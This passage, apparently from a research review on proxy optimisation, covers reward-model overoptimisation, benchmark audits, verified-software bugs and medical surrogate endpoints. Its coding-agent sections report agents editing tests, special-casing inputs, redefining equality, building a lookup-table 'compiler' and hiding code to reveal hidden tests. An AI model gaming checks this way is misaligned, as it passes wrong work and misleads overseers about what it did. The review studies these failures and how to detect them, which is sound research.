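In the theorem's proof, the proxy equals the expected gold reward given the data. Optimising such a proxy can't reduce the gold reward on average, so the theorem does not explain why gold scores fall. This property is another bridge premise, and trained reward models evidently lack it when their gold scores peak and decline. Aouad and colleagues also located each peak by looking at the gold scores, so a developer who saw only the proxy scores would not know when to stop optimising.

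A proxy's accuracy on ordinary examples is a poor guide to what happens when someone optimises it. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge short stories, then used these judges to train writer models. At each step the writer produced two stories for a prompt, the judge picked one, and training moved the writer towards it. Some judges reasoned before choosing and others answered at once. The reasoning judges agreed more often with the gold judge on a fixed set of stories, but the judges that answered at once trained better writers in seven of eight matched comparisons.

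The figures below are for a judge and a writer with 4 billion parameters each. The ratings are Elo scores computed from the gold judge's pairwise verdicts.

| Judge used in training | Highest gold rating |
|---|---|
| Reasons first, trained as a judge | 803 |
| Answers at once, trained as a judge | 961 |
| Answers at once, not trained as a judge | 476 |

After peaking at 803, the first writer's score fell to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, its best version would win about 85 per cent of comparisons with its last. An untrained reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge on only 60 per cent of the fixed pairs, compared with 83 per cent for the trained judge used for the first writer. The untrained judge's writer had a lower peak than the first writer but a higher score at step 460, at 542.

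Increasing the judge's size generally helped, even when the judge was already larger than the writer. The comparison between reasoning and direct judges is less secure, because they also differed in training method. The gold judge also answers without reasoning first, so it may share some of the direct judges' errors. A small follow-up with a different gold judge was inconclusive. The gold judge matched Reddit votes on 79 per cent of pairs of human-written stories, but that is little evidence of how well it judges stories that a model has optimised.

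### Rubrics and judges that credit too much

For tasks such as medical advice, developers often give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria to mark as met or not met. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as met. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades each answer twice, once with the judge used in training and once with a stronger judge from another model family, and counts the criteria that only the training judge marks as met.

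A constant error in a judge's scores cancels when two versions are compared, so if scores from the training judge rise while scores from the stronger judge fall, the training judge's scoring must have become more lenient as the policy changed. Suppose true quality falls from 60 to 55 while the judge's overestimate grows from 10 to 25. The score then rises from 70 to 80, and a gate would accept the change. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines reward hacking as training that raises the bias in the score while true quality stays level or falls.

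*RubricArmor* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments, policies satisfied the literal criteria of a rubric while their answers got worse overall. One response is to drop some criteria at random in each training step, so that the rubric varies from step to step.

The stronger judge can also be wrong. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a panel of three leading models and counts a criterion as met only if all three agree. If each model wrongly rejected 10 per cent of the criteria that an answer met, and their errors were independent, the panel would reject about 27 per cent of those criteria. This would create a gap between the training judge and the panel even without optimisation. A gap that grows during training is therefore better evidence of hacking than a gap at one moment.

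Writing better rubrics may reduce false credit, but the evidence is thin. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) fitted a rubric to the recorded outcomes of customer-service tasks. On new tasks, the judge passed 11.5 per cent of failed attempts with this rubric and 17.3 per cent with a generic one. This is a reduction of one third, although they describe it as roughly half as often. It also comes from only three comparisons, and if the rubrics were equally good, all three would favour the new one by chance one time in eight. Nobody optimised an agent against either rubric, so the result doesn't show whether the improvement would survive optimisation.

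### A legal model that stopped answering

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on yes-or-no legal questions. Their proxy rewarded citations, legal jargon and length, regardless of whether the answer was correct. They instructed the model to end each response with its answer.

On 320 new questions, the share of correct answers fell from 50 to 7 per cent:

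| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answered in the required form | 288 | 35 |
| Answered correctly | 160 | 23 |
| Average length (words) | 107 | 193 |

Most of the failures were therefore questions the model didn't answer. It was right slightly more often than before on the questions it answered, but 35 answers are too few to show an improvement. On a smaller set of 84 questions, it answered five and got one right.

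The likely cause is a limit of 256 tokens on each response. The proxy rewarded length up to about 308 words, which is more than 256 tokens can hold, so responses grew until they hit the limit and left no room for a final answer. This is the shared-budget problem that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe, with words as the resource and the answer as the omitted attribute. Sahoo and Shenk also offer a proof that not answering is the best response to such a proxy. But the proof assumes that leaving out the answer has no effect on the rewarded features, in which case including it wouldn't lower the reward either. They say that running the trained model with a higher limit would show whether it had learned to avoid answering or was being cut off.

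A separate "Confidence Theater Score", meant to measure how lawyerly a response looks, rose from 0.84 to 0.98 out of 1. This score was a diagnostic not used in training, and in practice it measured little except length. The training reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7, out of a maximum of 6.

The study covers one training run of one model, whose accuracy at the start was no better than a coin toss. But it does show that accuracy can fall a lot while the policy changes little. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, accuracy on the 84 questions fell from 50 to 33 per cent, while the logged KL divergence from the starting model was still below 0.01.

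### Repairs that pass every supplied test

A program can pass every supplied test and still be wrong, although test suites seem harder to satisfy by accident than a citation count. Suppose a function should return the largest number in a list. It starts with a running maximum of 0 and replaces it whenever it meets a larger number, so it returns 0 for the list (−4, −1) and fails a test where the correct answer is −1. One repair starts the running maximum at the first number in the list, which is correct. Another starts it at −1. Both repairs pass the failed test and every test with a positive number in the list, but the second returns −1 for (−5, −3), where the correct answer is −3. Only a test with a list of numbers all below −1 would distinguish the two repairs.

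*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how often coding agents produce programs like the second repair. Its 30 tasks range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see and run tests of individual features. Hidden tests combined those features in ways the written specification required. For a database, the visible tests might check joining and grouping separately, and a hidden test would use both in one query.

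All the agents came close to a perfect score on the visible tests. The agent Claude Code scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests, depending on how it searched for solutions. The gap tended to grow with the size of the program. The largest gap was 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000 lines. Size explained only part of the variation (R² = 0.21).

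One of the three search methods that Zhao and colleagues tried is effectively an acceptance gate, because it refines a program step by step and keeps the version with the best visible score so far. With the agent Codex, this method produced the largest gap of the three. With another agent, OpenCode, it did better on the hidden tests than a method that explores several branches. More steps did not reliably close the gap for any agent, and the worst gaps often widened.

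Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking. Some cases clearly are, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the test inputs in a table. But an agent that makes an honest attempt and fails to get the features working together produces the same gap. Stronger models had smaller gaps, which could mean that weaker models lack skill or that they take more shortcuts. *EvilGenie* (2025) adds that hidden tests also miss some problems, and that some agents attempted hacks without passing the visible tests. Whether an agent cheated or simply failed hardly matters for a guarantee about the visible score, because the program is wrong either way.

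### Tests that nobody can pass honestly

To separate shortcuts from lack of skill, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (*ImpossibleBench*, 2025) changed tests to contradict the specification. In one version they altered a single expected result, and in another they added a test that conflicted with an existing one. They told the agents to follow the specification where it disagreed with the tests. An agent can pass only by violating the specification, so the ideal score is zero.

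GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the altered tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of repairs to real software projects, and 2.9 per cent of those from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems. Each of these tasks had one expected test result changed. Some agents edited the tests despite an instruction not to. Others wrote special code for the tested inputs, made the program count its calls so that it could return a different output when given the same input again, or redefined equality so that every comparison returned true.

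The working conditions made a large difference:

- Instructions: with conflicting tests on LiveCodeBench, GPT-5's rate fell from 92 to 1 per cent when the prompt told it to stop and report faulty tests.
- A way out: on SWE-bench with conflicting tests, letting agents hand the task to a person cut GPT-5's rate from 54 to 9 per cent. It helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less.
- Repeated attempts: averaged over all models, allowing several submissions raised the rate on the same tasks from 33 to 38 per cent. It also raised the pass rate on the original tasks from 80 to 83 per cent.
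- Access: read-only tests stopped agents from editing them, but special cases and redefined comparisons still worked. Hiding the tests brought the rate close to zero and also lowered scores on the original tasks.

The near-zero rate with hidden tests is partly automatic, since an agent can hardly match a wrong result it has never seen. It doesn't show that the agents followed the specification more faithfully. The rates also don't measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, where an honest solution exists. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested models on unseen problems in an environment that did not leak the answers. Nearly all the models still searched for the answers, mostly on the hardest problems.

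A second model that reads the agent's work catches some of these violations. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, such monitors detected 86 to 89 per cent of violations on LiveCodeBench but only 42 to 65 per cent on SWE-bench, where violations were much more common.

### When optimising the proxy raised quality

Quality rose in several of these experiments. Gold scores rose and then fell in Gao and colleagues' runs, and the best attainable gold score kept growing with more data in Aouad and colleagues' experiments. Both proxies had learned from gold labels, so they started out positively related to the gold score. The legal proxy's recorded correlation with correctness, however, was about zero, and accuracy fell at each of the early checks. Stopping early can preserve a gain only if quality rises at first, as the covariance result for small amounts of optimisation also implies.

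Better proxies extended the useful stretch, but "better" has to refer to the outputs that optimisation produces, not to a fixed set of examples.

Access to the scorer is harder to compare across studies. The models in Gao and colleagues' experiment could only submit text for scoring, and Gao and colleagues caution that their curves may not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate the proxy. Coding agents can already read and run their tests, and sometimes rewrite them. Of these experiments, only *ImpossibleBench* varied access while keeping the tasks the same, so its results are the most direct evidence that access matters.

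A developer with a separate measure of quality could use it to stop at the peak, but using it to choose the version makes it part of the gate. Raychev and colleagues typically rated 47 snapshots of each writer. If all 47 were equally good and their rating errors were independent and normal, the highest-rated one would still score about 2.2 standard errors above the average. Measuring its quality fairly would require stories and judges that weren't used to choose it.

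## Audits of benchmarks, code and verified software

In most experiments, someone chooses a second measure of quality before optimisation begins, whereas an auditor inspects work that a test or a proof has already judged. Audits cover benchmarks and software that people use, but their findings depend partly on what the auditor chooses to inspect.

### Tests that reject correct work

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from real Python projects. Each task describes a problem, and an agent's change to the code, called a patch, counts as a solution if it passes hidden tests. The tests come from the change that originally fixed the problem, so they may check details missing from the description. Engineers screened the tasks in 2024 to remove unfair ones.

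OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these tasks. OpenAI picked the ones that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 82 tasks (59.4 per cent). In 49 of them, the tests required a particular implementation. One task was to make a diagram tool use Python's type hints, and its tests imported a function named get_annotation, so a correct patch that gave the function another name would fail. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for behaviour that the description did not mention.

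OpenAI selected tasks that a capable model kept failing, and an unfair test is one reason for such failures, so the 59.4 per cent rate does not apply to all 500 tasks. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the rate for the whole set would be 16.4 per cent. It could be higher, since a model may pass an unfair test by guessing what the original programmer did.

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) examined all of SWE-bench Verified. It used two language models to judge whether every reasonable correct fix would pass each task's tests, and flagged a task if both answers were no. This method flagged 89 per cent of tasks known to be unfair and 4 per cent of those known to be fair. Across SWE-bench Verified, it flagged 23 per cent of tasks. The rate was 85 per cent among tasks that none of the 30 best agents solved and 5 per cent among those that at least nine in ten of the agents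 solved, which shows how much OpenAI's selection of tasks mattered. But nearly all agents solved the known fair tasks, so the rate of false flags on hard tasks could be higher than 4 per cent.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, had earlier estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of the tasks were flawed. OpenAI's 82 tasks alone exceed that range, so either the engineers applied a stricter standard or the earlier estimate was too low.

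In February 2026 OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but it withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of these broken (27.4 per cent of the benchmark). Engineers judged 249 broken (34.1 per cent). OpenAI summarises the two results as about 30 per cent. Unlike the 59.4 per cent, this is a share of the whole benchmark, but it counts as sound the 445 unflagged tasks, which nobody reviewed in depth.

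The best model at the time passed 587 tasks, or 80.3 per cent. If 200 tasks were broken, 531 were sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count of broken tasks, it passed at least 105. Some of these tasks probably had tests that were too easy. On others, the model may have guessed or remembered the original fix. OpenAI found evidence of memorization on SWE-bench Verified, where GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly specify, and the model's reasoning mentioned the software release that had introduced it. A model can score higher on such tasks by recalling more old fixes, without getting better at new problems.

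Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, reviewed all 731 tasks, repaired 391 and removed 89. The audits of this one benchmark give very different rates:

| Reviewer | What counted | Share of 731 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and researcher | Broken | 27.4% |
| OpenAI's engineers | Broken | 34.1% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | Tests reject some reasonable correct fix | 35% |
| Dan and colleagues | Repaired or removed for any reason | 66% |

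The last figure does not measure how often verdicts were wrong. In 223 of the repaired tasks, the only task-specific change was to grading files, for example to run fewer irrelevant tests. Another 15 received new wording that did not correct a defect.

### Tests that accept wrong work

A test that is too lenient is easier to expose than one that is too strict, because a single wrong patch that passes proves the leniency. To show that a test is too strict, someone has to decide that a patch it rejected was correct, which usually means interpreting an informal description.

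Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined patches from three agents that had passed SWE-bench Verified, which runs only the test files that the original fix changed. When they ran each project's full test suite, 7.8 per cent of the accepted patches failed. They also generated tests to compare the accepted patches with the original fixes, and 29.6 per cent behaved differently. Different behaviour may still be correct, so they inspected 77 of the patches that behaved differently by hand and found that 28.6 per cent were certainly wrong. They estimate from these results that about 11 per cent of accepted patches were wrong.

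In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked more aggressively for errors that tests had missed. They had a language model write subtly wrong versions of the correct fix, kept those that passed the tests, and wrote new tests to catch them. In one task, the program had to pass on a database password as text. The original tests used only text passwords, so they accepted 25 patches that would fail on a password stored as a number. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously accepted patches from the 30 best agents, or 19.8 per cent. The top agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 per cent, moving it from first place to fifth. Language models also judged which altered versions were wrong, so some of the rejected patches may have been correct.

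Tests can also reject correct patches, and these errors can be just as large. Aggarwal and Hu had a language model relax the unfair tests and then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed them. With the relaxed tests, 61 per cent passed, which would add 33 to 60 tasks to each leading agent's total. This probably overstates the number of correct patches, because when they forced the model to relax tests that neither judge had flagged, 29 per cent of the failed patches on those tasks passed too.

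Errors from tests that are too strict and tests that are too lenient can offset each other in a total score, so the total could be nearly right while many individual verdicts are wrong. An acceptance gate that compares two versions task by task would rely on those wrong verdicts.

The kind of error an audit finds depends partly on which submissions it covers. OpenAI's first audit began with failures and found mainly tests that were too strict. *SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark of fixes with machine-checked proofs, audits only submissions that have already passed, so the audit can lower a score but never raise it. *Veritas* (2026) tried deliberately flawed answers on several benchmarks and found that most errors came from lenient grading. In τ²-bench, which tests agents on customer-service tasks, an agent that did nothing would have passed the database check in 24 of 146 tasks. By contrast,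 *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which had agents rebuild old software, reports 28 defects in its own checks, of which 24 rejected correct work and two accepted wrong work.

An auditor can rely less on judgement by running code. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) counts a test as too strict only if it rejects an actual alternative fix, and a patch as wrong only if an actual input exposes the fault. But a language model still decides whether the alternative fix is reasonable.

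### Passing tests and being usable

Even a perfect test of behaviour covers only part of what a software project needs, because maintainers also have to read new code, document it and change it later. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared test results with human review in two studies.

The first, METR's *Research Update* (2025), used 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the original programmers' tests 38 per cent of the time. METR's reviewers examined 15 of its patches, four of which had passed, and judged that none could go into the project without further work. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one did not implement the main function correctly. The reviewers estimated that the passing patches would take 26 minutes to repair on average. The original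 programmers had needed about 1.3 hours per task, so the agent's work may still have been useful. The evidence is limited because the reviewers were not maintainers of the projects and examined only four passing patches.

For the second study, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches from five models across 95 tasks, along with 47 of the human patches that the projects had originally accepted, without being told whether a person or a model had written each one. They approved only 68 per cent of the human patches, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, which turns a raw rate of 34 per cent into 50 per cent.

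On this scale, the maintainers' approval rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test score on average, with a standard error of 2.7. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. They rejected some for style, but others because they broke other code or did not solve the problem.

Dividing by 0.68 assumes the maintainers were as likely to reject good AI patches as good human ones. If they recognised some of the old human patches, 68 per cent is too high and the adjusted gap is too large. The agents also had only one attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review. METR says the results do not establish a limit on what the models can do.

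A constant gap between test scores and approval cancels out in an acceptance gate, so only a change in the gap matters. METR found that approval rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When it included only models that were the best available when released, the difference was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. There is good evidence that tests overstate usability, but only weak evidence that the overstatement is growing.

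METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. In a check on failed patches for 27 tasks, maintainers would have accepted a patch on only one. That seems hard to reconcile with OpenAI's finding that many tests reject correct work. The difference may arise partly because maintainers expect more than correct behaviour, so they can turn down a patch that the tests rejected unfairly. The sample is also small, and one in 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19 per cent.

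### A score that depends on what counts as cheating

METR also estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it tried to do this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. As METR (2026) reports, the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same agent setup. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depends on how METR treats these attempts:

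| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, so the scoring of a few attempts can greatly change a long estimate. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. A gate that compared the two models' point estimates would therefore reject GPT-5.6 Sol if cheating counted as failure and accept it otherwise. The scoring formula does not determine which treatment is right. METR relied instead on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably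 not far ahead of other models.

Finding that a model cheated on a task does not show whether it could have solved the task honestly. In their review of SWE-bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied published solutions word for word on 351 of the tasks it solved. The copying showed that the scores were unreliable, but when they blocked access to the site with the solutions, the model still passed 237 of those tasks (about two-thirds), perhaps from memory.

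Blocking the site was an intervention, which gives better evidence of a cause than inspecting finished work does. In the project to rebuild old software, 28 discrepancies turned out to be defects in the researchers' own checks, but the researchers had at first blamed the model for 27 of them. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) similarly argue in *EvalSafetyGap* that identifying one of Manheim and Garrabrant's four mechanisms requires evidence of the mechanism itself. Controlled tests of coding agents can provide this evidence by changing one condition at a time.

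### Losses behind a rising average

Suppose a system's accuracy rises from 90 to 92 per cent after an update. These figures are compatible with the following results, in per cent of cases:

| | New version correct | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version correct | 87 | 3 | 90 |
| Old version wrong | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 92 | 8 | 100 |

The update repairs 5 per cent of cases and breaks 3 per cent. Judging from the averages alone, it could have broken anywhere from 0 to 8 per cent. The broken cases can matter disproportionately, because people may have stopped checking results that the old version reliably got right.

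In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2021) found that a more accurate image classifier can still fail on many images that its predecessor got right. They called these errors negative flips. One of their remedies was to train the new classifier to keep its outputs close to the old one's, particularly on images the old one classified correctly.

Recent comparisons of language models often report only totals. On the revised SWE-bench Pro, at the settings that Dan and colleagues used, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 95.5 per cent of 642 tasks and GPT-6 Astra solved 96.9 per cent. Astra failed 20 tasks, and Sol could have solved anywhere from none to all of them. The totals therefore show that Astra failed at most 3.1 per cent of the tasks after Sol had solved them, but this limit is low only because both scores are close to 100.

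Direct counts of broken cases can be much higher, as they were for the greedy gate in the SAGE experiments. Dan and colleagues cite another count, from a separate team's repair of SWE-bench Pro. After that team blocked leaked solutions, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 failures became passes. Both runs used the same model, so these changes measure the effect of different test conditions, but they show that results can move both ways even when most move in one direction.

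Some flips are noise. If a model has an even chance of solving 10 per cent of the cases and always gives the same result on the rest, running the unchanged model twice will produce new failures on 2.5 per cent of cases, on average. The 3 per cent in the table could then be almost entirely chance. When Aggarwal and Hu repeated their audit of 138 tasks with identical instructions, the verdict changed on six tasks, although the numbers of correctly flagged unfair tasks and wrongly flagged fair ones each changed by only one. To measure the breakages that an update causes, a tester should also rerun the old version and count the cases it passed the first time but failed the second.

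Such checks on noise are not yet routine. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 benchmark papers, only 16 per cent of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Bugs in verified software

A machine-checked proof covers every case that its theorem describes, so it avoids the gaps of a finite test suite. But audits of verified software show that a proof can be valid while its theorem leaves out something users need, as with the translated theorems that a proof checker accepted.

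CompCert is a compiler that translates C programs into machine code. It comes with a proof that if it compiles a program whose behaviour the C language defines, the machine code behaves as the program requires. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested CompCert alongside widely used compilers such as GCC and LLVM. They used their tool, Csmith, to generate random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers, and compared the outputs of the compiled programs. Each program had only one correct result, so any disagreement revealed an error in at least one compiler.

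"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports more than 325 previously unknown bugs, found over three years. Every compiler tested, including the formally verified CompCert, silently produced wrong code for some valid programs. CompCert's wrong code came from its front end, the part that reads the C source, which its correctness proof did not then cover. The testing also exposed a fault in the formal description of the target processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number in one instruction. CompCert could therefore produce an instruction that the processor could not represent, although the assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected it.

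Csmith also found errors in the stages where the other compilers rearrange code to make it faster, but none in CompCert's verified equivalents. CompCert's developers then extended the proof to more of the front end, and by early 2011 about six years of processor time spent on testing had found no case where the development version produced wrong code. This is strong evidence that the proof prevented a kind of error that was common in other compilers. However, the tests would have missed any bug triggered only by programs unlike those Csmith generates.

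In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues report 16 bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, found through code review and testing. These three verified systems have to keep data consistent across several computers even when machines or networks fail. Some of the bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results to users.

| Where the bug lay | Number |
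|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the verified part to the network, disk and operating system | 11 |
| Specification | 3 |
| Tools used for verification | 2 |

Most of the bugs violated an assumption of the proof. In Chapar, for example, duplicated network messages could make the stored data inconsistent, because the connecting code did not provide the network behaviour the verified part relied on. In Verdi, a client could insert extra commands into a request because the connecting code packed messages incorrectly. With the specification bugs, by contrast, the software could do exactly what the theorem required and still not do what users expected.

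Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the verified protocols, the rules by which the machines coordinate, although they looked specifically for them. Such bugs occur in comparable unverified systems, so the proofs probably prevented some. The count of 16 bugs cannot show how much safer verification made the systems overall, because nobody searched matching unverified systems as thoroughly, and the search may have missed other bugs.

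The proofs did narrow down where to look for bugs. Most of the faulty assumptions concerned a small amount of code at the boundary between verified and unverified parts. The testing tools that Fonseca and colleagues built for those boundaries could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

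## Medical trials of surrogate outcomes

Medical researchers can often test directly whether a proxy score is misleading, whereas an auditor has to work it out after the event. In medicine, the proxy is called a surrogate. It is a quick measure, such as a laboratory value or a scan, used in place of a slower outcome that patients care about, such as survival. If researchers randomly give some patients a drug and others a placebo, the groups differ only by chance and by treatment. Comparing deaths in the two groups then shows whether a drug that improved the surrogate also helped the patients.

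### Fewer irregular heartbeats and more deaths

After a heart attack, many people have early extra heartbeats, which are a warning sign of sudden death. Doctors therefore prescribed drugs to suppress them. Nobody had verified that the drugs reduced sudden death, as the *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias* notes.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began enrolling patients in June 1987 to find out. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *The CAST trial*, the investigators first gave the drugs openly and looked for patients in whom at least one drug suppressed 80 to 90 per cent of the irregular beats. Only these patients entered the randomised comparison. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) gives the result for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, after an average of ten months:

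| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The drugs also increased deaths from irregular heartbeats, which they were supposed to prevent. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, puts the risk of such a death at 3.6 times the risk on placebo (95 per cent confidence interval 1.7 to 7.9).

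The investigators stopped both drugs in April 1989 because of excess deaths and continued with a third, moricizine. They stopped moricizine in August 1991 for the same reason, according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*.

Because of the selection before the trial, a gate that checked each patient's surrogate outcome would have approved treatment for every patient in the trial. The placebo patients had gone through the same selection, so it cannot explain the difference in deaths. It does limit who the result applies to, since all the patients had had a heart attack within the previous two years. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have since applied the finding too broadly to other heart conditions.

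### Better cholesterol and more deaths

People with low levels of HDL cholesterol have more heart attacks, even if a statin has lowered their LDL cholesterol. Torcetrapib raises HDL by blocking a protein called CETP. *Effects of torcetrapib in patients at high risk for coronary events* (Barter, Caulfield and Eriksson, 2007) reports a randomised trial in 15,067 patients. All of them took the statin atorvastatin, and some also took torcetrapib.

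| Measure | Change with torcetrapib |
|---|---|
| HDL cholesterol after one year | Up 72.1% |
| LDL cholesterol after one year | Down 24.9% |
| Systolic blood pressure after one year | Up 5.4 mm Hg |
| Rate of major cardiovascular events | Up 25% (95% confidence interval 9 to 44%) |
| Rate of death from any cause | Up 58% (95% confidence interval 14 to 119%) |

The trial ended early. At the interim analysis, 82 patients taking torcetrapib had died, compared with 51 of the others, according to MDedge.

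Both cholesterol measures moved in the desired direction, so a gate that required improvement on each would still have accepted the drug. The rise in blood pressure was a warning, but a gate would have caught it only if blood pressure was one of its measures.

The cause of the deaths remains uncertain. Patients on torcetrapib had a higher risk of death if their potassium fell more or their bicarbonate rose more, which suggests a side effect unrelated to cholesterol. But the investigators made this comparison after seeing the results, and they could not rule out harm from blocking CETP itself.

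### Prentice's criterion

In both trials, the surrogate predicted the outcome in people who had not taken the drug, but that correlation doesn't show what happens to the outcome when a drug changes the surrogate. Extra heartbeats may predict death partly because heart damage contributes to both, and suppressing the beats doesn't repair the damage (a causal failure, in Manheim and Garrabrant's terms). A drug can also do harm in ways unrelated to the surrogate.

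Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a stricter definition. A surrogate must be a measure for which a test of "the treatment has no effect on the surrogate" is also a valid test of "the treatment has no effect on the true outcome". His main condition for this, simplified to a single point in time, is

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate).

Among patients with the same surrogate value, the treatment must make no further difference to the outcome. The surrogate must also predict the outcome, and the treatment's effects on it must not cancel out exactly.

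CAST shows how the condition can fail. The drug suppressed extra beats, but deaths increased. Either patients with the same number of extra beats had a different risk of death with the drug than without it, or fewer extra beats sometimes meant a higher risk, or both.

Prentice's example is breast cancer screening, with a diagnosis of advanced cancer as the surrogate for death. Suppose that 40 per cent of women with an advanced diagnosis die of the disease, and 2 per cent of the others do. If screening reduces advanced diagnoses from 5 to 4 per cent of women, deaths fall from 3.9 to 3.52 per cent. This calculation works only if screening leaves both death rates unchanged. The definition of "advanced" must therefore be broad enough that other cancers are rarely fatal, and narrow enough that women with an advanced diagnosis have the same prospects whether or not they were screened. Prentice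 points out that meeting one of these requirements makes the other harder to meet.

With data on both the surrogate and the outcome, researchers can test whether treatment still predicts the outcome once they account for the surrogate. A small trial may miss a real remaining link, so passing this test is weak evidence, much like passing a "no detected harm" rule. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* adds that the test ignores common causes of the surrogate and the outcome. A surrogate can therefore pass even if the treatment's effect on it doesn't cause the effect on the outcome.

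Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about finding surrogates that qualify. He cited the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, where important differences between the groups in blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol did not produce the expected difference in deaths from heart disease.

### The surrogate paradox

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, showed that a treatment can improve a surrogate that has a positive effect on the outcome and still make the outcome worse, even when the surrogate meets several formal definitions of a surrogate. They named this the surrogate paradox.

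In *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates*, VanderWeele (2013) gave three possible reasons why a treatment can improve a surrogate but harm the outcome. The treatment may harm the outcome by another route, as torcetrapib perhaps did. Something else may influence both the surrogate and the outcome, making their correlation misleading. Or the treatment may improve the surrogate in some patients, while the surrogate affects the outcome in different patients.

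The last cause is the least obvious, and an invented trial of 100 patients shows how it works:

| Patients | Change in surrogate | Effect of one unit of surrogate on outcome | Change in outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | −2 | +1 | −2 |
| Average of all 100 | +0.7 | +0.1 | −0.2 |

In this example, the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate, and there is no confounding. A researcher may know the treatment's average effect on the surrogate and the surrogate's average effect on the outcome. Both are positive, and multiplying them predicts a gain of 0.07. The actual result is a loss of 0.2, because the surrogate rose in patients who did not need it to rise.

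Researchers have looked for conditions that exclude the paradox. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) uses three from earlier work by Parast and colleagues:

1. Patients with a higher surrogate value tend to have better outcomes.
2. For every level of the surrogate, at least as large a share of treated patients as of untreated patients exceeds it.
3. At any given level of the surrogate, treated patients have better outcomes than untreated ones.

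These conditions are enough because two changes turn the untreated patients' average outcome into the treated patients' average. Under the first two conditions, shifting the untreated patients' surrogate values to match those of the treated patients cannot make outcomes worse on average. Under the third, then replacing the untreated outcome at each surrogate level with the treated outcome improves the average.

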